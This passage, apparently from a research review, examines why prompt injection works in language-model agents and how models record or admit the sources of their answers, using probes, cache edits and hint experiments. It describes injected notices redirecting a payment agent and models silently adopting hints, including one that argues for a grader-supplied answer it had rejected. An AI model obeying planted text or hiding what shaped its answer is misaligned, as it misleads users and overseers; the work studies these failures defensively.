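They found a similar relationship for ordinary injections against agents. They kept the planted request the same and varied only the text around it, which changed how strongly the probes classified the request as coming from the user (its "Userness"). Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness is measured from the model's activations while it reads the page, so it predicts the outcome before the model writes anything.

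For the agent paying the supplier, the wording of the notice matters more than it should. The original notice reads like an announcement on a web page, and a model may treat it with some caution. The same false claim could be more dangerous if it read like the agent's own working notes. The experiments did not measure this directly, because the planted text always served to get a harmful request through. A false fact doesn't have to overcome a refusal, so it may work even if it resembles the agent's notes less closely.

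### Misperception or disobedience

Ye and colleagues conclude that prompt injection works because models misperceive roles, mistaking planted commands for commands from their users. Alternatively, a model may register the correct role somewhere but follow the planted command anyway, because its training has not made the role matter enough. In that case, more training on conflicting commands should help. If models misperceive roles, such training may only teach them to recognise familiar attacks, leaving them vulnerable to new phrasings.

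The strongest evidence that models misperceive who is speaking is that the probes, though trained only on tags, still tracked style. Tags and style must therefore affect the model's activations in similar ways. Misperception would also help explain why absurd justifications succeed. A model that mistakes them for its own conclusions may not check them for fraud, just as people don't normally check their own.

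But these probes were trained on web text in which only the tag varied, so they found the direction in the activations that best separates the tags under those conditions. When a passage in user tags sounds like reasoning, its style may push the activations strongly along that direction while another direction still records the tag. A linear probe trained on text with every combination of style and tag could show whether the activations still encode the correct role. If they do, the model has the information about who is speaking but seems to rely on something else.

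The evidence linking scores to success has a similar gap. Ye and colleagues changed the text, which changed both the probe score and the model's behaviour. Something else about the rewritten text, such as how persuasive or familiar it was, might explain part of both changes. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, change the activations along the probe's direction, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

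The role a model perceives also can't fully explain what it does. In Ye and colleagues' results, 30% of the attacks on agents failed even in the group with the highest Userness. They plausibly attribute this kind of resistance to memorised attacks: the model recognises a request for secret files as suspicious whoever seems to be making it.

Other work suggests that tags have more influence. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models learn to weigh text by its role even without special training, because in most of their conversation data the model follows the system message. After training, a model gives less weight to tool output than to user messages, and text mistakenly placed under a privileged tag has more influence than it should. The training results from 2026 also support this view. GPT-5-Mini became more robust to kinds of attack and kinds of task that it had not practised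 on, which is hard to explain if it only memorised attacks. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) found that the influence of style and of tags varies among newer open-weight models, and that tags matter a good deal on some.

Misperception is therefore a convincing explanation for forged reasoning in the models that Ye and colleagues studied, but a less certain one for prompt injection in general. They probed four open-weight models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and could not probe the GPT-5 models, because outsiders cannot access their activations. They also assume that a role corresponds to a direction in the activations, which a linear probe can detect.

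They make one argument that holds whichever reading is right. A model can learn to treat text that sounds like reasoning as suspect. But if it can't tell planted reasoning from its own, it has to treat both as suspect, which makes its own reasoning less useful to it. Similarly, an agent that treats every request to upload a file as a possible attack will also resist uploading one when its user really wants it to. A model that could reliably identify the source of text could treat only outside text as suspect.

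### Making roles harder to confuse

Developers have tried to make the boundaries between roles clearer in the text, in the training and in the numbers that represent each token.

StruQ, a 2024 method by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, separates the trusted instruction from the data with special delimiters and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data. The delimiters only help if an attacker can't fake them. *When Context Gets Root* describes an attack that imitates role markers to make tool output look more privileged, so the software has to keep such imitations out of the data. StruQ is also stricter than the hierarchy proposed by Wallace and colleagues, who point out that StruQ teaches a model to ignore every instruction in the data, while their method lets it follow the ones that fit the task. Ignoring every instruction suits a program that only translates or summarises, but it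 would be a problem for a coding agent that is supposed to follow a project's README.

SecAlign (2025), from some of the same researchers, uses preference training on pairs of responses, one that sticks to the real task and one that obeys the injected instruction. The training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of training for their pairs of competing tasks, so their gains of 34.3 and 19.4 points suggest how much it can help small models. Some of their models scored above 100% on the measure of resistance, meaning they did better on a task when it came with a conflicting instruction than when it came alone. Chen and colleagues regard this side effect as over-defence and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts.

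A more basic problem is that a model can do well in this kind of training without learning anything about roles. According to Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to separate roles may learn a shortcut based on position. In most training examples, the trusted instruction comes before the untrusted text, so a model that learns to follow whatever comes first will get these examples right. It will also get most benchmark questions right, because benchmarks usually have the same order, but it will fail when the order changes.

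The training pairs that Chen and colleagues built rule out shortcuts based on wording, since every instruction can appear in either role, but they don't obviously rule out a shortcut based on position. The system message normally comes before the user's message, so a model that always obeyed the first message would give the right response every time. Their benchmarks test conflicts in which the system outranks the user or a tool, or the user outranks a tool, and the higher-ranked message usually comes first there too. Some of the improvement could therefore come from position. Researchers could check by moving the trusted instruction to the end or putting long stretches of harmless text in front of it.

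Instructional segment embeddings are meant to mark the role of every token instead of only the boundaries. A model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. As Guo and colleagues explain, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model learn an additional vector for each role and add it to the embedding of every token in that role. The word "verified" then starts out as a slightly different vector in a web page than in a user's message. ASIDE, a method by Egor Zverev and colleagues (2025), gets a similar effect by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens, so that a word's vector points in a different direction when the word is data than when it is part of an instruction.

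These methods have a clear advantage over tags and delimiters. An attacker can write text that sounds like a user or imitates a tag, but can't write an embedding, because the software assigns it according to where the text came from. The drawback is that developers have to build these methods into the model and train it to use them, which customers of a commercial model can't do. A role signal added at the input could also weaken as the text passes through the layers, just as style outweighed tags in the models that Ye and colleagues probed. Sanjay Kariyappa and Edward Suh (2025) add the signal to the intermediate layers as well. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether such defences change how a model represents roles or only teach it to recognise more attack patterns. This test would be useful for all the methods described here, because benchmark scores don't distinguish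 between the two.

Even a perfect role signal, like the tags, would stop marking a claim's origin once the model repeated the claim in its own turn. Software outside the model can track untrusted data across such steps. Without such software, the model would need an internal record that the claim came from a document.

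## How models record whether an answer came from a document

As a model reads a document and answers a question about it, it stores internal vectors for every token. For simple facts, researchers have found a record in these vectors of where the answer came from. A probe can often detect whether the model read its answer or recalled it, and editing the vectors can change what the model later reports as its source. But the record may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it.

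### Probes that read the source

Early probes relied on contradictions between the context and what the model had learned in training. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) first had a model complete a sentence such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of" to find out what it had learned. They then put a false statement, "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", before the same incomplete sentence and had the model complete it again. They labelled the answer as coming from the context if it was "Japan" and from stored knowledge if it was still "the USA". They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the model's activations and tested it on kinds of fact left out of its training data. On the best model, the classifier was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

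The document and the model's memory always disagreed in this test, so the classifier may have learned to predict which one the model follows when they conflict. Models gave their stored answer more often when the subject was common in training text, so recognising a famous name would have helped the classifier. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only a correlation and did not test cases where the two sources agree.

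*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) avoids conflicts by using a pipeline, AttriWiki, that gives a model only one possible source for each answer. The pipeline picks a name from a Wikipedia passage and uses three prompts to test whether the model can produce the name without the passage. If any prompt succeeds, the pipeline deletes every mention of the name from the passage, so the model has to complete a sentence like "The town is called ..." from memory. If all three fail, the model can get the name only from the passage, so the pipeline leaves that name in and deletes a different one.

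This produced about 24,000–27,000 examples for each of three open-weight models with 7–8 billion parameters. The best probes scored 0.96 on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each source and averages the two results (1 is perfect). Classifiers given only the words of the passages scored about 0.66. The wording therefore helps identify the source, but the activations contain much more information about it.

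The probes also classified 92–99% of cases correctly on two other sets of questions, SQuAD and WebQuestions. But every SQuAD question in this test came with a passage containing the answer, and no WebQuestions question came with a passage, so a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would have done just as well.

Brink and colleagues tested for this shortcut by pairing questions that the models could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. When the unrelated passage contained the answer, a simple probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's score fell almost to chance. So the probes respond partly to the answer being in the text, whether or not the model got it from there.

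The best evidence that probes also detect whether a model used the document comes from the contradictory prompts that Tighidet and colleagues designed. Each prompt contains a statement that answers the question, so only the model's choice of source varies. The AttriWiki probe scored 0.77–0.81 on these prompts without further training, compared with 0.64–0.76 for probes built with the earlier method.

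Models also made more errors when they used the wrong source. When a model needed its memory but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to about 70% more common. When it needed the passage but relied on memory, they were about 30% more common. A company could use a probe like this to detect when its chatbot is ignoring the policy document it was given. But many answers from the right source were also incorrect, and each model needs its own probe. AttriWiki also leaves out numbers and dates, so nobody knows how well its probes would work on details such as a supplier's account number.

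### Comparing runs with and without the document

If a model has memorised a document, its output doesn't show whether it read the words or remembered them. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to find a difference inside the model. They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring, after reality monitoring, a human ability that psychologists study.

The method runs the model with the passage in its context and again without it, and compares the internal vectors. For each selected layer $\ell$, it computes

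$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \langle h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0},\; v_\ell \rangle$$

Here $h_\ell^{c}$ is the vector at the last token with the passage, and $h_\ell^{0}$ is the vector without it. The direction $v_\ell$ is the one along which the difference between these two vectors varies most across 100 sample passages. The brackets measure how far the difference extends in that direction. A classifier then combines the scores from all the selected layers.

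The classifier predicts whether a passage was in the model's training data. Across nine models, its AUC was 0.71–0.95. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random passage from the training data above a random new one, so guessing gives 0.5. Methods based only on the probability the model assigns to the text scored 0.55–0.60.

Yu and colleagues say that this does not verify the source of any answer. A model that saw a passage in training can answer from memory, but it may instead read the answer from the passage in its context. A new passage can also resemble something the model has memorised. The researchers had no examples where they knew which source the model had used, so they could not test whether the classifier detects the source.

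Even the labels for which passages were in the training data are doubtful. The supposedly familiar passages come from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the new ones from after February 2018. The models all date from 2024, so they may well have trained on the later passages too, and the classifier may partly be distinguishing older from newer text. Matching the passages by topic lowered the classifier's score only slightly on the three models tested. But on another dataset the classifier did no better than chance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how that dataset separates familiar from new text.

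### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, demonstrate this with false claims that sound more or less authoritative. Their prompts say either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" to that effect, and then ask for the colour of grass. One small model followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time. (The word "verified" in the notice about the supplier's bank details could plausibly have a similar effect.)

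The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates confident claims from rumours. Adding four times the average difference along this direction made the model follow the rumour 76% of the time, but such a large change doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to choose between its sources. To test this, they ran pairs of prompts that differed only in how authoritative the claim sounded, and swapped the naturally occurring values along the direction between the two prompts. This removed 30–68% of the difference in behaviour, depending on the model, while swapping values along random directions removed almost none.

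The result was very different for facts about US states and countries. A direction learned from one set distinguished confident claims from rumours almost perfectly in the other, but exchanging values along it changed the model's choice by less than 4 percentage points. Shih and colleagues edited only one layer at a time in this test, so a broader edit might have done more. A company that put such a probe into its agents could still have detected the distinction almost perfectly, even though editing it this way hardly affected what the model did.

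### How a model produces a source report

Afendulev and colleagues edited the key-value cache to find out what a model's source report depends on. They started with 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols, and the authors of books, and tested four open-weight models with 7–32 billion parameters. In each run, the model read a one-sentence document and answered a question. It had instructions to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted what the model knew, and to answer from its own knowledge otherwise. It then had to say whether its answer came from "context" or "knowledge". For the question "What is the capital of France?", the normal results were:

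| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers considered three explanations for these reports. When asked about the source, the model might reread the document to see whether it contains the answer. It might check whether the answer fits its existing knowledge. Or it might use a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

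The answer alone can't determine the model's report of its source, because "Paris" gets both reports in the table. To separate the remaining possibilities, the researchers let the model finish its answer, then edited the cache and asked where the answer came from. All versions of the document had the same number of tokens, so vectors from one run could replace those at the same positions in another.

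#### Changing the document

In one test, the model read that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's vectors, or replaced them with those of a sentence about Ottawa, and kept the vectors for the question and answer. The model still reported "context" as the source of its answer, although it could no longer have found Tokyo by checking the document again.

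The reverse edit made no difference either. The model first read about Ottawa and answered "Paris" from memory. When the researchers then replaced the document with the sentence saying that Paris is the capital of France, the model still reported "knowledge".

None of these edits changed any of the four models' reports. The models could read the new documents, since they quoted them correctly when asked. So in this setting, a model doesn't produce its source report by checking the document in its context.

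#### Transplanting the question and answer

The researchers then left the document unchanged and replaced the vectors for the question and answer. They took two runs that both ended in "Paris", one with the sentence about Paris and one with the sentence about snow, and copied these vectors from the first run into the second. The second run's text, including the sentence about snow, stayed the same, but the model now reported "context". Copying the vectors in the other direction made the model report "knowledge" even though its context contained the sentence about Paris.

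The model's report followed the transplanted vectors in every case, on all four models. Transplants between runs with the same type of document changed nothing. With paragraphs from Wikipedia, 97–100% of reports followed the transplant.

Replacing only the question's vectors could make a model misreport where its answer came from. Qwen3-8B had answered "Tokyo" after reading the false document. The researchers then replaced the question's vectors with those from a run with a neutral sentence. The model always reported that "Tokyo" came from its own knowledge, although in 97% of cases it could still find "Tokyo" in the document when asked. The same edit had this effect only 26% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B, so models differ in where they store information about an answer's source.

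#### Steering the report

A transplant replaces everything in the question-and-answer vectors, including information that has nothing to do with the source. To isolate the relevant part, Afendulev and colleagues computed the average difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, and added it to the vectors or subtracted it from them:

$$d_{\ell}^{s} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}_s|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}_s}\left(x_{\ell,i}^{s} - y_{\ell,i}^{s}\right), \qquad V'_{\ell,t} = V_{\ell,t} \pm \alpha\, d_{\ell}^{s(t)}$$

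The symbols have these meanings:

- $\ell$ is a layer of the model, and $s$ is a stretch of text, either the question ($Q$) or the answer ($A$).
- $i$ is one of the facts in $\mathcal{F}_s$, the set used to find the direction for that stretch, and $|\mathcal{F}_s|$ is the number of facts in it.
- $x_{\ell,i}^{s}$ is the average value vector over the stretch in the run with the true document, and $y_{\ell,i}^{s}$ is the same average in the run with the irrelevant one.
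- $d_{\ell}^{s}$ is the resulting direction.
- $V_{\ell,t}$ is the original value vector of a token $t$, $V'_{\ell,t}$ is the edited one, and $s(t)$ is the stretch that the token belongs to.
- $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit is as large as the average difference between the two kinds of run.

Adding the direction should make the model report "context", and subtracting it should make the model report "knowledge". The researchers tested this on the two smaller models, with kinds of fact they had not used to find the direction. At $\alpha = 3$, the edit reversed 98.9–100% of reports for all four kinds of document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

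In the France example, subtracting the direction after the model had answered "Tokyo" made it report "knowledge". The model could still repeat its answer and quote the document that said Tokyo, so the edit hadn't removed its access to either one.

These edits were three times the natural difference, which invites the same objection as the large pushes in the experiment on purple grass. At $\alpha = 1$, the edit reversed no more than 43% of reports in any condition, and often none. But a further experiment largely answers the objection. The researchers began with a full transplant and then put back only the original component along the direction:

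$$v_{\text{clamp}} = v_D - \langle v_D, u\rangle u + \langle v_R, u\rangle u$$

Here $v_D$ is the transplanted value vector, $v_R$ is the original one, and $u$ is the direction scaled to length one. The formula replaces the transplanted vector's component along $u$ with the original vector's component. Applying this correction to the values and a similar one to the keys reduced the share of reversed reports from 100% to 1.1% on one model and 0% on the other. Copying only the component along these directions, at its natural size, reversed 97.9% and 100% of reports, respectively. So a small part of the natural difference between the original and transplanted vectors accounts for nearly the whole effect.

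#### Steering the answer

The researchers also applied the direction while the model was still reading the question and writing its answer. For example, a model that had read that the capital of France is Tokyo, and was told to rely on the document, would normally answer "Tokyo". Subtracting the direction at $\alpha = 2$ switched the answer to the stored one, "Paris" in this example, in 71% of cases on one model and 51% on the other.

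In the opposite test, the instructions warned that the document might contain errors, and the model answered from memory. Adding the direction made it adopt the document's answer in 85% and 73% of cases. Random directions rarely had this effect, although on one model they switched 24% of answers towards the document. The information the model uses to report its source therefore seems closely connected to how it chooses that source.

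Models also appear to store other judgements about their answers before stating them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer a question and then rate their confidence. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the information behind the rating was already present at the line break immediately after the answer. Copying the vector at that position from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, though the question and answer stayed the same.

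### Available or used?

The cache experiments show that a model's report of its source depends on a trace of earlier processing, but the trace may not record which source the model used. The models reported "context" whenever the document contained a relevant statement and "knowledge" whenever it didn't, so a trace that recorded only whether the document contained such a statement would have produced the same reports.

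On three of the four models, most of the trace lies in the question's vectors. When both runs had the same answer, transplanting those vectors alone changed 75–100% of reports, while transplanting the answer's vectors alone changed 0–3%. A model finishes processing the question before it writes any of the answer, so most of the trace on these models can't be a record of having written the answer. It may record a decision about which source to use, or only that the document addresses the question.

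A decision at that stage is plausible. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied how models that handle both text and images respond to documents that contradict their stored facts. When the question named a person or building in text, attention to the document weakened the parts of the model that normally retrieve stored facts about that subject. When the question showed a picture instead, the model recognised the subject too late for this to happen. One model, Gemma 3 12B, answered with its stored country for a building 2% of the time when given the building's name, but 83% of the time when given a photo. The gap varied a lot between models and kinds of question, and some showed no gap.

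Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate having a document available from using it. They kept the false document the same and changed the instructions, so that the model answered from the document under one set and from memory under the other. They computed a new steering direction from the difference between these two conditions, after subtracting the effect the instructions had with an irrelevant document. Applying this direction to the answer's vectors removed 72% of the "context" reports for false documents on one model and 100% on the other.

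This suggests that the trace contains some information about whether the model used the document, since the document was equally available under both sets of instructions. But the answers also differed, for example "Tokyo" under one set and "Paris" under the other, and the direction may partly reflect that difference. The researchers also don't regard the direction as a pure measure of use.

A better test would also hold the answer constant. Researchers could leave the sentence about Paris in the context but block the model's attention to the word "Paris", so it had to supply the answer from memory. If it still gave "context" as the source, the trace would have to reflect the presence of a relevant document.

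The results also call for caution because the researchers kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report before any edits. This makes sense for finding out what changes a report, and it usually excluded no more than 8% of runs. But the experiments therefore explain how models produce the expected reports, not how often reports are right in practice. A wrong report might come from a faulty trace, or from a model that fails to use a good one. The tests also used only one wording of the source question and very short documents.

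### When the document and stored knowledge agree

The difference between availability and use matters most when the document agrees with what the model already knows. In the example with the true sentence about Paris, the expected report was "context". But the researchers had already checked that the models could answer from memory, so the models would have answered "Paris" without the document.

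Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use a stricter definition. They count a piece of information as influencing an answer only if the model would rarely have given that answer without it. To test this, they withhold the information and ask the question four more times. They count the information as influential if the model repeats its answer at most once, and as not influential if it does so three or four times. They exclude cases where it repeats the answer twice. By this standard, the report that the answer came from the context is right for "Tokyo" but wrong for "Paris".

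The stricter definition doesn't fully capture use either. A model may copy "Paris" from the document even though it could have recalled the answer without it. Withholding the document shows that the model didn't need it, but not whether the model copied the answer when the document was available. Zhou and colleagues therefore say they measure dependence, not what the model relies on internally.

When the context and the model's stored knowledge both contain the answer, probes don't settle which one the model used. The AttriWiki probe classified 87% of such answers as coming from the context, and Afendulev and colleagues would presumably have got the same result with their source question. But Islam and colleagues found that when the two sources agreed, models' explanations aligned more with stored knowledge. Both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model doesn't fully explain the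 disagreement.

The tasks may explain some of the difference between the two results. The AttriWiki test used questions whose answers are phrases in a passage, while the agreeing cases in the other study came from questions about common sense and reasoning. The probes may also be measuring different things. The AttriWiki probe was trained on examples where the answer was either in the passage or missing from it, so it may favour "context" whenever the answer is in the passage. Neither result can be checked against agreeing cases with a known source, because there are none. In many agreeing cases the correct source may be "both", which neither the AttriWiki probe nor the one-word source report allows.

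A report of "context" therefore means only that a relevant document was available; the model may also have had independent support for the answer. This matters to anyone who wants to check a document against the model's opinion, because an answer the model would have given anyway is some evidence that the document is right. The supplier's account number is a simpler case. The model has no stored number that could have produced it, so "context" would be the right report by any standard.

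### Conclusions that take several steps

In nearly all of these experiments, the answer was a short fact that the model could find in the document or in its stored knowledge, whereas an inferred conclusion is in neither. Afendulev and colleagues turned off the Qwen models' thinking mode. When they asked the models where an answer came from, the only options were "context" and "knowledge", so a model that had inferred its answer couldn't have reported this correctly.

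Islam and colleagues come closest to studying inference, because some of their questions need more than one step. They track the balance between stored knowledge and the document at each token of the model's explanation. Explanations with invented content relied heavily on stored knowledge, while those that stayed faithful to the document were more balanced. But the method can attribute a token only to these two sources, not to inference. If a model reached a false conclusion by wrongly combining two facts from the document, the method could only attribute that conclusion to some mixture of stored knowledge and the document.

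The paying agent's decision to use the new account is an example. The vectors for the account number may contain a trace of the web page it came from. When the agent writes its conclusion, the vectors for the new tokens draw on the page, the earlier steps, and what the model knows about payments. The trace might carry over to the conclusion or fade with each step. It might also survive for the account number but not for the claim that somebody verified it.

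Researchers could use the transplant method to test this. In one run, they could have a model derive a conclusion from two documents over several steps. In another, they could give it a document that states the same conclusion in the same words. They could then have the model repeat the conclusion in both runs, swap the vectors for the repeated sentence between runs, and ask whether it had read or inferred the conclusion. If its answer changed with the vectors, the model would have a trace that distinguishes conclusions it inferred from those it read.

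## Whether stated reasoning admits a supplied answer

In the cache experiments, the models reported a source when asked. A person supervising an agent more often reads its chain of thought for signs that a conclusion came from the context. Hint experiments test whether such signs appear. Researchers put a suggested answer in the context, see whether the model adopts it, and check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning. These experiments come closest to directly testing whether a model can tell a supplied conclusion from its own, because the researchers know what the model answered without the suggestion.

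### How a hint experiment works

A model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then answers it again with a hint that favors an option it didn't choose, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of switches where it does. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer, and many use this rate to measure faithfulness.

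The rate needs a correction because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 100 four-option questions, and its reasoning admits using the hint in 45 of them. The raw rate is 45%. Suppose it also switches 20 times to one of the two remaining options. The hint didn't recommend those, so they suggest that about 10 chance switches land on any given option. About 10 of the 100 switches to the hinted option were then probably chance too, and the corrected rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. With $n$ options, the formula is

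$$R = \frac{V}{H - O/(n-2)}$$

where $H$ is the number of switches to the hinted option, $O$ is the number of switches to other options, and $V$ is the number of admissions.

This correction assumes that chance switches spread evenly over the options. This assumption fails when the hint is correct, because a model that gets a question wrong once often gets it right on a second attempt. If repeated runs without the hint showed that 30 of the 100 switches would have happened anyway, the rate would be 45 out of 70, or 64%.

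The strength of a hint's influence also varies, which a single pair of runs can't show. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) put each question to small models 200–500 times with and without a hint. In two models, "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average. A shift of 2 would raise an option's probability from 25% to about 71%. When the prompt said the hint came from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift was still 0.44, which would raise 25% to 34%. Hints inside a mock retrieved passage also shifted answers, and an explicit warning not to trust them only weakened the effect. These models have roughly 2–3 billion parameters, so larger ones may be better at telling reliable hints from unreliable ones.

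### How often models admit using a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in where the correct answers to example questions appeared. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning never mentioned it. Even *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critique of this literature, treats the experiment as refuting the naive view that a question affects the answer only through the stated reasoning.

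In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Many people took these figures to mean that stated reasoning is unreliable.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used more explicit versions of the six hints on 12 open-weight models and found an overall rate of 69.7%. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The rates for the five hints that add text were:

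| What the hint claims | Acknowledgement rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models were most open about hints that looked like cheating and least open about the false claim that they had reached the answer themselves. That claim is the clearest example of an injected conclusion. It seldom worked in this wording, changing the answer in 650 of nearly 6,000 attempts. But in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin prefilled the suggested answer in the model's own turn and asked the model to explain its reasoning. This changed more answers than either of their other two kinds of hint. A planted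 answer therefore seems more dangerous when it appears in the model's own turn than when a sentence merely attributes it to the model.

Rates also varied from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rates depended more than they should on the choice of judge. A second method of judging the same transcripts raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure.

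Redwood Research, an AI safety group, couldn't reproduce that earlier figure either. In its project *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, an automated system ran experiments that a person had designed. The result came close to 39% only when an older model, Claude 3 Opus, was the judge. R1 also followed incorrect hints much less often than Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported, and Redwood found no explanation. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than any absolute rate.

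Redwood mainly wanted to check a statement in Anthropic's reports on its new models, that these models hardly use such hints any more. The project tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed hints. The Claude models did so less often than the older ones in the 2025 study, especially when the hint was wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints about as often as the Claude models, or more often, and rarely acknowledged them, although the earlier GPT-5 had been fairly open about using hints. Newer models are evidently not always more open about this. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out an admission that the model used a hint.

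All thirty models acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap came from questions that a model would have answered correctly on a second attempt, and removing the questions where that happened in repeated runs reduced the gap to 19 points. This is mildly encouraging, because planted conclusions are usually false. But a model may mention a wrong hint because it conflicts with the model's own working, and the paying agent has none that could conflict with a false account number.

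People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned it, but only 28.6% of final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young thinks the models suppress the admission, but final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning.

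### Hints that arrive through a tool

Planted claims usually reach an agent through a tool result rather than the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two locations using identical text. The text revealed a user's preference, for instance that the user was politically conservative, and the model had to answer a question on which people disagree. The judge looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference.

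All 15 open-weight models stated this decision less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed the decision less when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it.

Part of the gap may be an artefact. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the user's preference only 43–58% of the time, so some probably matched by luck, with no influence for the reasoning to mention. Matches were rarest for raw material in a tool result, which is also where the reasoning mentioned the influence least often, so lucky matches may make up a larger share of the cases there. The direction of the result is still worrying because it was the same on every model.

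### Three explanations for silence

A model that adopts a hint without mentioning it may lack any internal information about the hint's influence. It may have this information but fail to report it, or it may treat the hint as not worth mentioning, much as a person solving a crossword doesn't write down who suggested a word.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the information is missing, neither a probe nor a request should reveal it. If the model has the information but doesn't report it, a probe should find it, and editing the relevant activations should change what the model says about the hint. If the model merely treats the hint as unimportant, it should mention the hint when asked to name its sources.

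Mirtaheri and Belkin probed three small models for the hint, using only cases where the reasoning didn't mention it. At the end of the reasoning, the probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in two of the models. In one test on Qwen-3-8B, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The model apparently returned to the hint as it approached its answer. But the hint was still in the context, and probes recovered it even when the model gave a different answer, so these results show only that the model had encoded the hint.

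The more relevant probe distinguished cases where a model switched to the hinted answer from cases where it would have chosen that answer anyway. It did so better than GPT-5-nano did from the full written reasoning, though only slightly better on the Llama model. Another probe, applied before the model had written any reasoning, predicted switches with an AUC of 0.65–0.82.

This is good evidence that something inside the model reflects the hint's influence, but it doesn't prove that the model has a record of being influenced. The two groups differ in what the model would have answered without the hint, so the probe may detect that the model originally favoured another option, or that it was unsure. An outsider could infer the hint's influence from that, but the model might be unable to use it in a report. Stronger tests would be to edit the activations, as Afendulev and colleagues did for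 simple facts, or to train a model to predict what influenced it.

In one of Redwood's transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that the prompt supplied an answer, so that information was available when it wrote its response. The question described a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, and the prompt contained grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a legal guardian for her. The model's reasoning repeatedly favoured offering insulin and letting her refuse it. It noted that the code gave B as the answer and that it shouldn't rely on this, and ended by rejecting B. Its visible response then argued for B on the grounds that doctors might have overlooked a subtle cognitive problem, and never mentioned the code. One judge counted the trace as an admission and another didn't.

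The third explanation also has some support. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that models write statements that help them with the task, and mentioning a hint often doesn't help. Gema and colleagues tested something close to this by telling models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. If models omitted sources only because they habitually leave out unimportant details, this instruction should have largely removed the gap in unacknowledged use between user messages and tool results. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about user messages. Unacknowledged use of tool results clearly fell only on GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek models.

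A simple request isn't enough for most models, which suggests that many failures to mention a hint involve more than a judgement about relevance. But a model may simply fail to follow the request, so its silence doesn't prove that it lacks the information. The explanation could also differ between hints. A model might treat a professor's opinion as worth mentioning but have no usable record of how a pattern in the examples affected its answer.

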